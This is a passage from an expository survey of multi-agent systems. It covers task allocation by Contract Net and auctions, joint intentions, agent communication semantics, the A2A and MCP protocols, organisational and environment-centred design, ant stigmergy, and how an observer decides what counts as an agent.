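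*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) identifies an easier class of systems, in which finding the best policies is NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete. In these systems, the agents' observations together reveal the full state, and no agent's actions affect another agent's observations or part of the state. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action costs the same, finding the best policies takes polynomial time. This gives some mathematical support to Simon's advice to divide a system where the connections are weakest, though that advice is hard to follow if the job itself connects the agents at every step.

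Communication can also remove the extra difficulty. If both agents could report every observation to each other with no delay or other drawback, they would have the same history and could work from the same estimate, as a single agent does. But real messages take time and bandwidth, and Ana may not want Ben's agent to know about her medical appointments, so designers have to decide which messages are worth sending.

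### The Contract Net

One answer is to send messages only when there is work to give away. Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol, which DaimlerChrysler's engineers later adapted, in 1980 for networks of cooperating problem solvers. An agent with a task takes the role of manager, and the agents that might do it are potential contractors. They exchange four main kinds of message:

1. The manager announces the task. The announcement describes the task briefly and states who is eligible, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
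2. Agents that are eligible and interested send bids. An agent may hear several announcements and bid only on the task that suits it best.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to one agent, which becomes the contractor.
4. The contractor reports its progress and finally its result.

The roles are temporary. A contractor can become a manager by dividing its task and announcing the parts. Contractors choose which announcements to bid on, and managers choose among the bids.

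Suppose Ana is preparing for a client's visit. Her agent has three tasks to give out: slides, a product demonstration and a written report. Ben, Carla and Dev each have time for only one task. Their agents can bid on a task by stating how many hours it would take.

| | Slides | Demonstration | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben** | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **Carla** | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| **Dev** | 7 | 8 | 4 |

Ana's agent announces the slides first, and Ben's agent wins with the lowest bid, 2 hours. Only Carla's and Dev's agents are left to bid on the demonstration. Carla's bids 9 hours and Dev's bids 8, so Dev gets it. Carla then gets the report, which will take her 5 hours. The total is 15 hours. Each task went to the lowest bidder available, but another allocation takes only 10 hours: Carla makes the slides (3), Ben builds the demonstration (3) and Dev writes the report (4).

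The order of the announcements caused the loss. If Ana's agent had announced the demonstration first, then the slides and the report, the same bidding would have produced the 10-hour allocation, but it had no way of knowing this beforehand. The agents can't easily repair the result afterwards. If Ben and Dev swap tasks, or Dev and Carla do, the total stays at 15 hours, and if Ben and Carla swap, it rises to 17. Only a rotation among all three people reaches 10, so agents that trade in pairs, and only when a trade saves time, keep the 15-hour allocation.

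Ana's agent could instead announce all three tasks together, collect all nine bids and compute the best allocation. This works well for three tasks, but it makes her agent a central scheduler that must wait for every bid. If new tasks keep arriving, the agent will never have all the bids.

### Auctions and honest bids

Smith's contractors were parts of one problem-solving system and had no reason to lie. Now suppose that Ben, Carla and Dev are freelancers, and that Ana's agent pays the winner for the hours in its bid. The slides would take Ben 2 hours. If his agent guesses that the next-lowest bid will be 3, it should bid 2.9, so that Ben is paid for 0.9 hours he doesn't work. If it overestimates the next-lowest bid and bids too high, the task goes to somebody slower.

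A different payment rule removes the reason to exaggerate. The lowest bidder wins but is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. Ben's agent bids 2 hours, Carla's bids 3 and Dev's bids 7, so Ben makes the slides and Ana pays him for 3 hours. The economist William Vickrey analysed this rule for sales in 1961, and it works the same way for buying services.

To see why honesty is the best policy, let *c* be Ben's true cost and *b* the lowest bid from anyone else. An honest bid wins when *c* is less than *b*, and Ben then gains *b* − *c*. Bidding above *c* changes the result only when *b* lies between *c* and the bid, and Ben then loses a job that would have made him a profit. Bidding below *c* changes the result only when *b* lies between the bid and *c*, and Ben then wins a job that pays less than it costs him. This holds whatever the other agents do, so Ben's agent doesn't have to model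 them, which is a considerable advantage in a system of encapsulated agents. The drawback is the extra hour that Ana pays.

Economists have generalised the rule to auctions of several goods at once. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, the seller chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids, and each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Bidding honestly is again the best strategy, provided every bidder enters only once.

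Makoto Yokoo and colleagues showed that this condition matters. Suppose the firm auctions its meeting room for a morning and an afternoon. Ben's agent bids 10 for the whole day. The whole day is worth 8 to Ana and half a day is worth nothing to her, so an honest bid from her agent loses. But her agent could enter under two names, one bidding 10 for the morning and the other 10 for the afternoon, and win with a total of 20. Each name owes the amount by which its presence reduces the value the other bidders get. The others would get 10 without the first name, and they still get 10 with it, because the second name counts as one of them. So the first name pays nothing, and by the same calculation neither does the second. Ana gets the room all day for free, although Ben valued it more.

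In the mathematical model, one agent cannot appear under several names, because the set *I* lists every agent once. A real auctioneer has to find out who the bidders are, and software can easily create new names.

### Joint intentions and conventions

An award determines who will do a task, but circumstances can change before the task is finished. Suppose Ben is building the demonstration and Carla is making the slides when Carla's agent learns that the client has cancelled the visit. The slides are no longer needed, so her agent drops that goal. If it tells nobody, Ben will keep building a demonstration that is no longer needed either.

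Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque addressed this problem in their theory of joint intentions, which they set out in *Teamwork* (1991). Two agents that merely have the same goal are not yet a team. A team has a joint persistent goal, which requires the following:

- The members mutually believe that they have not yet achieved the goal.
- They mutually believe that all of them want to achieve it.
- Each member keeps the goal until the team mutually believes that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A member that privately reaches one of these conclusions must then make it its goal to bring the others to the same belief.

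The last condition helps Ben. Carla's agent may stop working on the slides, but it can't leave the team until the others know about the cancellation.

Mutual belief is demanding because it requires that Carla's agent believes the client has cancelled, Ben's agent believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. If messages can get lost, no number of them is enough to establish it. Ben's agent can acknowledge the news, but it doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement has the same problem. Practical systems stop after one or two messages despite the remaining risk.

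In a 1993 article, Jennings developed a more practical version that distinguishes commitments, which are pledges to do something, from conventions, which are rules about when an agent should reconsider a commitment and whom it must then tell. He proposed that all coordination reduces to these two elements. The Contract Net fits this description because awarding a contract creates a commitment, and the duty to report is a convention.

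His 1995 paper on industrial systems turned the idea into a model called Joint Responsibility, which adds a commitment to a shared plan, because a plan can fail while the goal remains worth pursuing. If the demonstration software crashes, Ben and Carla need a new plan, but if the client cancels, they should stop altogether. An agent reconsiders the plan, and must tell its partners, when the plan's outcome is already available, when the plan would no longer lead to the goal, or when somebody can't carry out a step or has failed to carry one out correctly.

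Jennings tested the Joint Responsibility model on the management of an electricity network. One agent diagnosed faults from alarm messages, another worked out which area had lost power, and a third supplied both with data from the control system. The first two agents could help each other, because knowing which area has lost power rules out some faults. But if the alarms didn't indicate a real fault, both had to stop. In experiments, groups of agents that used the model did better than groups that lacked it. This supports the rule that an agent should tell its partners when it drops a task. It is weaker evidence for the full theory of mutual belief, since a much simpler notification rule might have produced most of the benefit. The agents also all worked for one operator, so none of them could have gained by staying silent.

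### What a message means

Agents from different builders need a common language to coordinate. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, appeared in the early 1990s. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes its central feature as an extensible set of operations called performatives, such as "ask" and "tell". A performative specifies what the sender is doing with the message's content, so the receiving agent can tell whether "the room is free at three" is a report or a question. KQML's successor was the Agent Communication Language (ACL) from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body. ACL draws on speech-act theory, the philosophical study of how people do things such as promise or request by speaking. Each ACL message has separate fields for its sender, receiver and content.

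FIPA defined performatives by what the agents believe and intend. To inform Ana's agent that the room is free, Ben's agent must believe that it is free and must not believe that Ana's agent already has a view on the matter. The intended effect is that Ana's agent comes to believe it too.

Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody can check whether an agent follows such a definition. Ana's agent receives the message but cannot look inside Ben's agent to see whether it holds the belief. A standards body could not check this either, even with a full record of the messages. If the room turns out to be occupied, Ben's agent may have lied or made an honest mistake, and only a lie would have broken the standard. This objection follows almost directly from the definition of an agent, because encapsulation hides the internal state that the language uses to define its messages.

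Singh proposed defining messages by their public consequences instead. In the version that he and others later developed, a message creates or changes a social commitment, written C(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*): agent *x* is committed to agent *y* that if *p* happens, *x* will bring about *q*. Suppose Ben's agent offers to move his Tuesday meeting if Ana's agent gives up the large room. The offer creates C(Ben, Ana, room released, meeting moved). Once Ana's agent releases the room, Ben's agent must move the meeting unless Ana's agent frees it from the obligation. If the deadline passes and neither has happened, Ben's agent has broken its commitment. Anyone who can see the messages, the room bookings and the diary can verify this without knowing what Ben's agent believed.

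Even a report can work this way, because an agent that informs another of something can become committed to its truth. Ben's agent is then answerable for a false statement whether or not it believed what it said.

Public commitments require somebody who can observe whether an agent has kept its word, which is easy for a room booking and difficult for "I will analyse this carefully". Somebody must also penalise broken commitments, or agents may break them openly. The definition also no longer distinguishes an agent that lied from one that was mistaken. Ana would want to know which was true of Ben's agent before dealing with it again. For agents from different owners, Singh's approach is still the better basis for a standard, because a rule that nobody can check gives them no protection.

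### A2A

Language-model agents have brought a new generation of standards. Sander and colleagues compared nine actively used open-source protocols and found that many have overlapping functions but cannot work together. The field has consolidated a little. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, absorbed IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol that August. Version 1.0 followed on 12 March 2026. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that the stable version is now 1.0.1 and that 1.1 is a release candidate.

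The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is close to the canonical model in how it encapsulates agents. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an early version of the standard, includes a principle of "opaque execution", which means that agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The client, which is the agent requesting a task, cannot see the other agent's memory or which model it uses.

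Suppose Ana asks her agent to book a trip through a travel company's agent. Her agent first fetches the company's Agent Card, a structured file at a fixed address on the company's website. The card gives the company agent's name and provider, the web addresses where it accepts messages, how a client can prove its identity, and a list of skills with descriptions and example requests. Ana's agent then sends a message. The company's agent can answer at once or create a task, which has its own identifier and a fixed set of possible states. The task can be submitted, working, or waiting for more information or credentials, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

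The "rejected" state gives the travel agent a standard way to refuse a task, so A2A preserves the difference between an agent and an object that must carry out any request. The states that wait for input allow some negotiation. If Ana's dates are impossible, the travel agent can pause the task and ask for others.

A2A lacks much of the older machinery, however. None of the eleven operations in version 1.0 is a call for bids. Ana's agent can send the same request to five travel agents and compare their answers, but its developer has to design the auction. A2A also has no performatives. Each message is labelled as coming from the "user" or the "agent" side and contains text, files or data. The model that reads "I can get you there by noon" has to interpret it as a promise or an estimate. Language models are good at this kind of interpretation, which is presumably why the designers could do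 without a formal vocabulary. But two models may interpret the same sentence differently, and the protocol does not record what either side is committed to.

The task states are closer to Singh's approach than to FIPA's, because both sides can see them and they don't refer to beliefs. But they still rely on accurate reporting by the agent that does the work. When the travel agent marks a task as completed, A2A does not verify that the ticket exists. The skills on an Agent Card have a similar weakness because the provider writes them, and Ghumare compares their example requests to product copy. The protocol can enforce some of the card's technical entries, though. For example, an agent whose card does not offer push notifications must return an error if a client asks for them.

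Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, met these limits when they put three specialist agents behind A2A, as they describe in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. They found that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it. A client can prove its own identity to the remote agent, but if Ana's agent and Ben's agent both work through the same assistant, the remote agent may be unable to identify which of the two people it is serving. The engineers would still choose A2A, because the alternative was to write a separate interface for each specialist.

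How widely agents use the protocol is less clear. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists more than 150 supporting organisations and reports production use in supply chains and financial services. Rijo reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it. An organisation can support a standard without using it much, so the number of supporters is weak evidence of how often agents from different owners work together.

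### MCP

Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. The foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools and data, which is far more established. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits when the protocol's fifth version came out on 28 July 2026.

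The division between the two protocols resembles Jennings's distinction between agents and objects. Ana's agent uses MCP to call the diary's "add meeting" tool, which it expects to run, but uses A2A to ask another agent, which may refuse. The July version of MCP makes tools even less like agents. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a server, the program that provides the tools, may now send a request to the client only while handling one from the client. Earlier versions only recommended this. A tool can send a question such as "Delete three files?" in the middle of a job, but it cannot start a conversation, so over MCP it cannot be proactive in Jennings's sense.

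The same version removes the session, the continuing connection that let a server remember a client between calls. Each request now contains everything the protocol needs, so any copy of the server can answer it, which makes large services easier to run. A server that has to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to include in later calls. A2A, by contrast, gives every task an identifier that lasts until the task ends.

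Neither protocol determines what kind of program is at the other end. Ghumare notes that the same server often accepts tasks from other agents through A2A and uses MCP to carry them out. A developer can also put a complete language-model agent behind an MCP tool. The calling agent then sees an ordinary tool, although the program behind it may be planning and delegating work of its own.

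## The view that organisation and environment come before agents

The canonical view begins with agents, then adds their relationships and the environment they share. One group of multi-agent researchers thought designers should begin instead with the organisation, meaning the roles and groups that stay in place while individual agents come and go. Another thought they should begin with the environment, which it treats as a part of the system to be designed. Both groups accept that agents with boundaries exist, but doubt that focusing on the agents is the best way to explain or control what the system does.

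### Agents, groups and roles

Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003) set out the organisational position in *From Agents to Organizations*. They criticised what they called agent-centred design, which they found in standards of the time such as FIPA's. In agent-centred systems, any agent may send a message to any other, every agent offers its services to the whole system, and each agent has to restrict access to itself.

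They thought this was unsafe because, if nobody controls who talks to whom, every agent must check the credentials of everyone who contacts it, and a fraudulent agent can easily "act as a pirate". In Ana's firm, a stranger's program that got onto the network could ask every calendar agent for its owner's movements, and would succeed wherever a developer had forgotten the check. Agent-centred platforms also had no way to make part of a system private, as ordinary programs do, so a designer could not hide the sales department's agents from everyone else.

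Ferber and his co-authors also complained that such systems are hard to open to outsiders. If messages are about beliefs and intentions, all the agents need the same language and a very similar internal design, which excludes a simpler program that could have done the job. This was an objection to requiring beliefs in the first place, whereas Singh had objected that nobody can check whether an agent has the beliefs that FIPA's messages require.

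Their alternative, the agent/group/role model, describes a system without mentioning any agent's mind. It has three basic concepts:

- An agent is anything active that communicates and plays roles in groups. It may be as simple as an ant or as clever as a human.
- A group is a set of agents with something in common, who can talk freely to one another.
- A role is a position in a group. Its description covers what an agent must satisfy to get the role, what the agent may then do, and what others can expect of it.

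Every agent belongs to at least one group and plays at least one role in each of its groups. A further rule governs communication. If agent *x* sends agent *y* a message *m*, some group *g* must contain both of them:

*x*.send(*y*, *m*) ⇒ ∃*g*: member(*x*, *g*) ∧ member(*y*, *g*)

A designer can therefore control which agents may communicate by choosing which ones share a group. Agents outside a group cannot see what happens inside it.

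The designer can also link roles. Under a correspondence, an agent that plays one role automatically plays another, as when a department's delegate becomes its representative on a firm-wide committee. Under a dependence, an agent may take a role only if it already has another. For example, the director of a laboratory must also be one of its researchers.

All this specifies what agents should do but leaves open how they do it. A thermostat, which Jennings did not count as an agent, could fill a role in such an organisation. Ferber and colleagues still allowed developers to use beliefs and goals when writing a particular agent, but wanted that work to come after specifying the organisation.

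### An auction house

Suppose an auction house sells used office furniture and lets anybody's agent take part. Its designer defines three kinds of group. The entrance has a gatekeeper and candidates. The auction room has an auctioneer, sellers and buyers. The system creates a new contract group, with one buyer and one seller, for each sale. Ferber and his co-authors use a similar arrangement for online shopping, with a broker in place of the auctioneer.

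Carla wants a desk. Her agent cannot contact the auctioneer because they share no group, so it joins the entrance group as a candidate, which any agent may do. The gatekeeper checks that Carla has paid a deposit and admits her agent to the auction room as a buyer. The auctioneer offers a desk, and Carla's agent wins it with a bid of 80. The system then creates a contract group for her agent and the seller's, where they arrange payment and delivery without the other bidders seeing. A dependence ensures that only the winning buyer can take the buyer's role in that group.

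The designer never had to describe how Carla's agent decides what a desk is worth, so the agent could be a language model or a ten-line script. If the auctioneer's program crashes, another program can take over the role and the buyers can carry on as before.

The gatekeeper can also deal with a problem that no bidder can solve alone. Ana's agent got the meeting room for free by entering an auction under two names, and better design of Ben's agent would not have stopped it. A gatekeeper could have prevented this by admitting each person only once, but it would still have to find out who is behind each agent. The organisation provides a place for that check but doesn't make it easy. The system's security also now depends heavily on the gatekeeper, because a pirate that gets past it can send messages to everyone in the auction room.

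Because a role description does not by itself make an agent follow it, researchers on electronic institutions add norms, which are rules that the system's infrastructure enforces. In an electronic institution, agents meet in "scenes", such as registration, bidding and payment, and each scene has its own communication protocol. The designer specifies how agents in each role may move from one scene to the next.

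Weyns, Omicini and Odell (2006), in *Environment as a first class abstraction in multiagent systems*, distinguish two ways to enforce a norm. The infrastructure can make a forbidden action impossible, or it can allow the action, detect it and impose a sanction. The auction house can use the first method for bids by discarding any below the current price, but it can't use it to make Carla pay. Instead, it can record an obligation when her agent wins, and if she hasn't paid by the deadline, it can keep her deposit and exclude her agent from later auctions. The obligation binds whichever agent has the role of winning buyer, so the auction house doesn't need to know anything about that agent's goals.

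Prevention is more reliable than punishment, but it works only for actions that pass through the institution's own software. If Carla and Dev agree by email not to bid against each other, the auction house can't prevent the agreement, because it can observe only that the two agents don't bid for the same desk.

### The environment as something to design

The two approaches have moved towards each other. Ferber, Michel and Baez (2004), in *AGRE*, added physical environments to the agent/group/role model. Researchers who start from the environment count roles and groups as one kind of structure that an environment can provide, but they also assign the environment many functions unrelated to roles.

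Weyns, Schumacher and colleagues (2005), in *Environments in multiagent systems*, complained that most agent research treated the environment as something in the agents' "minds", the sum of their data about their surroundings. They argued that some jobs belong outside the agents. Suppose two robot footballers kick a simulated ball at the same moment. Each agent can only attempt a kick, so something outside both has to combine the attempts and work out where the ball goes.

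In the 2006 article, Weyns, Omicini and Odell define the environment as the part of the system that provides the conditions for agents to exist and mediates their interaction and their access to resources. They call it "first-class", meaning that it is a separate building block with its own responsibilities. It gives the system its spatial and social structure, contains the resources, carries messages, and can enforce rules. It can also run processes that continue regardless of what the agents do, such as deleting old data. Unlike an encapsulated agent, it must be open to observation by agents, at least the part that concerns them.

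A planner who uses the mathematical model normally takes *T*, the function that governs how the environment changes, as given when looking for good policies. Weyns and colleagues treat much of *T* as open to design. Ana's firm could program every calendar agent to negotiate over the meeting room and check that nobody else has taken it. Or it could install a booking system that rejects double bookings, which would prevent the conflict even if some agents were badly written.

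Weyns and colleagues describe a larger example, a joint project with Egemin, a manufacturer of automated warehouse systems. Driverless vehicles move loads along fixed paths. They can do little to their physical surroundings except pick up and put down loads, so the engineers gave their agents a virtual environment to write in. It contains a map with a sign at each junction that gives the expected travel time to a destination by each exit, based on average driving times. An agent that finds an aisle congested leaves a mark there, which raises the expected travel time for others and fades with time. Before its vehicle moves, an agent also marks the area the vehicle will occupy along the next stretch. If this area doesn't overlap with any other vehicle's marks, the vehicle drives on, and its agent removes the marks afterwards.

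This environment is spread across the vehicles, each of which keeps its own copy and exchanges updates with others nearby. The agents can ignore most of this complexity because the environment looks to them like one shared map. The design shows that an environment can do much of the coordination, though Weyns and colleagues do not compare it with a central traffic controller. The marks also depend on the reliability of the agents that leave them, so a faulty vehicle that reports congestion in an empty aisle will divert the others until its mark fades.

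### How ants find the shorter path

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared space. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term to explain how termites build. Termites don't have to send each other messages to build a pillar. One drops a scented pellet of soil, the scent attracts others, and they drop their pellets in the same place until the pillar forms.

Parunak (1997), in *Go to the Ant*, proposed such colonies as a model for engineers. He defined a multi-agent system as a set of agents, an environment and the coupling between them, and gave the environment a process of its own that can change its state without any action by the agents. For ants looking for food, this process is the evaporation of pheromone, the scent that they leave on the ground. Each ant follows five rules:

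1. Avoid obstacles.
2. Wander at random, but tend towards any pheromone nearby.
3. Drop pheromone steadily while carrying food.
4. On reaching food with nothing to carry, pick some up.
5. On reaching the nest with food, put it down.

None of the rules involves path length, yet colonies find short paths. Biologists showed this by connecting a nest to food with a bridge that had one short and one long branch. Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz (2000), in *Ant algorithms and stigmergy*, explain that the ants that take the short branch both ways return first, so for a while that branch has more pheromone. This attracts more ants, which leave more pheromone.

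Dorigo and his co-authors also describe Ant System, an algorithm that reproduces this effect by having each artificial ant deposit an amount *Q*/*L* on a path of length *L*. In each round, a fraction ρ of the old pheromone evaporates:

new pheromone = (1 − ρ) × old pheromone + number of ants × *Q*/*L*

Suppose there are two paths, of length 10 and 20, and *Q* is 20. An ant then adds 2 units to the short path or 1 unit to the long one. Let ρ be 0.5, the value that worked best in tests of Ant System. Both paths start with 100 units, and 100 ants choose between them in each round, with probabilities proportional to the pheromone. In the first round, 50 ants take each path. The short path keeps 50 of its old units and gains 100, so it has 150. The long path keeps 50 and gains 50, so it has 100. In the second round, 150/250 of the ants, or 60, take the short path. On average, the process continues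 like this:

| Round | Ants on short path | Ants on long path | Pheromone on short path afterwards | Pheromone on long path afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 195 | 90 |
| 3 | 68 | 32 | 234 | 77 |
| 4 | 75 | 25 | 268 | 63 |
| 5 | 81 | 19 | 296 | 50 |
| 10 | 95 | 5 | 372 | 14 |

The ants converge on the short path because a unit of pheromone attracts the same number of ants on either path, but each ant on the short path leaves twice as much pheromone. On average, the short path's share of the pheromone therefore grows in every round. No ant compares the paths or needs to know that there are two.

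Evaporation speeds this up by removing the effects of early choices, when the ants knew nothing. Without it, only 76 ants would take the short path in the tenth round. Evaporation also removes trails that are no longer useful. If the food at the end of the short path ran out after round 10 and no ant left more pheromone there, the path's 372 units would fall below 1 in nine rounds.

The method can also fail. When experimenters opened a short branch 30 minutes after a long one, the ants kept using the long one. Under the rule above, a new path with no pheromone attracts no ants and so never gets any. Stigmergy also needs enough traffic. If there are too few termites, the scent of one pellet disappears before the next termite arrives, and no pillar forms. In problems with many possible routes, pheromone alone tends to commit all the artificial ants to the same mediocre one, so Ant System makes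 them weigh distances as well. On small route-planning problems, Ant System performed about as well as other general-purpose methods but worse than the best specialised ones.

The canonical view fits such a system awkwardly because no agent has the designer's objective. The designer wants short paths, but each ant just carries food home. If the colony is stuck on the long branch, an engineer who examines the ants one by one will find them all following their rules correctly. Parunak cautions that simulations of this kind are only suggestive, since other rules might produce the same behaviour in real ants. That matters more to a biologist than to an engineer, who only needs rules that work.

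### How much Jennings had already conceded

Jennings could reply that his model already included organisational relationships as a basic part, and that he had proposed a social level for describing whole organisations. Ferber and his co-authors acknowledge this proposal but say that he did not develop it. They also quote Jennings and Wooldridge's warning against the misconception that agent systems "require no real structure".

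The reply became stronger in 2003, when Jennings himself, with Wooldridge and Franco Zambonelli, extended the Gaia design method. As Weyns and colleagues summarise the new version, designers first analyse the environment, sketch the roles and interactions, and write organisational rules for the whole system. They then choose an organisational structure and use it to complete the roles and interactions. They decide which agents to build only in the final phase.

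This settles much of the dispute about the organisation, but less of the dispute about the environment, which Gaia represents mainly as a list of resources that agents can read, change or use up. Weyns and colleagues considered this representation too limited because it includes hardly any of the active functions they had in mind for the environment.

The remaining disagreement is about which element a designer should fix first and where responsibility lies when the system goes wrong. Suppose a buyer in the auction house wins a desk and never pays. Someone who starts from agents will look for a fault in the buyer's agent, or ask why the seller's agent trusted it. Someone who starts from the organisation will blame a role that lets buyers bid without a sufficient deposit. Someone who starts from the environment will blame software that releases the desk before the money arrives.

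All three repairs might work, so where the responsibility lies depends on what the designer controls. Ana's firm owns every calendar agent, so its engineers can put a rule in the agents or in the booking system, whichever is cheaper. An auction house that admits strangers cannot rewrite their agents. It can only change the roles, the norms and the software through which they act, so the rivals have the better argument there. The DaimlerChrysler line also gives them some support, because its engineers prevented deadlock with rules for the whole line even though one company owned all the agents.

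The weakness of these rival views is that somebody still has to supply agents that can fill the roles, such as that of an auctioneer. In the 1990s, writing a sufficiently flexible agent was often the harder part of the job, which may be why so much research concentrated on it.

### Identity from relationships

Language models have made roles much easier to fill, which gives the organisational view new relevance. Signs of this include Dignum and Dignum's 2025 call for explicit models of institutions and proposals to govern AI agents through institutions. Current products also separate roles from the agents that fill them. In Claude Code, the text file that defines a custom sub-agent persists, while a new instance can do the work each time. The file resembles what Ferber and colleagues call an organisational structure, meaning what persists when individuals enter or leave.

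If instances are so easy to replace, an agent's identity might also depend on its position among others. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines that personhood is a status that a community confers, and that no inner property such as consciousness settles who has it. They describe personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations". To be addressable, an entity needs a stable name or location so that others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to account. The bundle contains what the entity owes others and what they owe it, and a community can put together different bundles for different entities. The proposal is about persistent agents that remember past interactions, not the underlying models.

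Two of their examples come from existing law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage it caused, which is useful when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and its personhood rests on relationships in which it has shaped their lives and they have a duty to look after it. Leibo and his co-authors suggest that a community might one day see an AI in a similar way if it had taught the community's children for generations. They also quote the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who called the Western picture of a person as a bounded, self-contained whole "a rather peculiar idea" among the world's cultures. Jennings's agent, with its clear boundary and its own objectives, looks a lot like that picture.

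The relational and canonical accounts identify Ana's calendar agent differently. Suppose the firm replaces the model, rewrites the scaffold and moves everything to another machine. Someone who identifies agents by inspecting the software would have good reason to call the result a new agent. But Ben's agent still deals with it under the same name and still expects it to give up a room next week, as it promised, so in terms of obligations it is the same agent. Conversely, if a stranger runs an exact copy at home, the copy has no standing in the firm and nobody there owes it a room, even though it has all of the original's data.

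This is a sensible way to keep track of promises when the software changes often. However, it is a proposal about which concepts would be useful, and Leibo and colleagues support it mainly with legal and historical examples, which cannot show how well it would work for AI agents. It also relies on an address that others can trust. They suggest registration with an authority or a cryptographic identity, but if two running programs have the same cryptographic key, Ben's agent will identify both as Ana's. The name is enough to establish who owes Ben a room, but an engineer who has to stop the program that is double-booking rooms still needs to find out which of the two it is.

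## The view that an agent's boundary depends on the observer

Researchers who begin with the organisation or the environment still assume that a system contains agents and that anybody can see where each one ends. Others argue that whoever describes a system decides which parts of it to treat as agents, so somebody with a different purpose could draw the boundaries elsewhere and be just as correct.

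### The intentional stance

This view owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its maker built it to do, as when one expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Ben takes the intentional stance when he expects Ana's calendar agent to turn down a Friday meeting because it "wants" to keep her afternoon free.

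For Dennett, it makes sense to call something an agent if the intentional stance helps to predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as its goal, "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, merely reacts to the position on the board, but its mechanism is a huge list of numbers, while its goal, to win at Go, takes a few words to state.

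Jennings similarly wrote that the choice of which components of a complex system are primitive is "relatively arbitrary" and depends on the observer's aims. For example, a salesperson in Ana's firm deals with several calendar agents, while a programmer repairing one of them sees a mail reader, a scheduler and a database. Jennings also required agents to be clearly identifiable, which is compatible with this view if the observer is the designer, who chooses the components and then builds them with boundaries. Agents are harder to identify in a system that already exists.

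### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's contrast into a calculation. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal. The observer starts with a collection of possible rules and a collection of possible goals. Let *D* be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the rules, and *G* its probability averaged over the goals. If the observer initially thinks that the two kinds of description are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

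P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons, and a triangle with that goal takes a shortest route, apart from some proportion of mistakes. Each possible rule is a table that gives the next move for each of 24 combinations of the triangle's last move and what is directly ahead of it. The scores below are negative logarithms of *D* and *G*, so a lower score means a better prediction.

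| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | about 300 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | about 900 to 1 for agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | about 100,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | about 12 to 1 for device |

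In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The device description scored 64.5. An observer who assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout would score the agent description at 92.1 and conclude that the triangle was a device. An observer who saw the same moves but allowed for occasional changes of goal would score the agent description at 30.3 and conclude that the triangle was an agent. Each conclusion has odds of more than a trillion to one.

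The result also depends on which goals are listed. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals. The calculation also requires "a clearly identified system", as Orseau and colleagues put it, with its inputs and outputs already separated from everything else. It can help decide whether Ana's calendar program is an agent, but not whether the program and its database are one system or two.

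### Agents as systems that would adapt

Goals can predict behaviour well by accident. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as if that were its goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) excludes such cases by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

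In the simplest example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and slides to the other with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, with probability 0.3, so it should go right. If an experimenter instead usually puts the cheese on the left, and lets the mouse find out, the mouse will start going left.

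Kenton and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a procedure:

1. List the variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Change the rule behind one variable at a time, hold the other rules fixed, and record which rules change in response.
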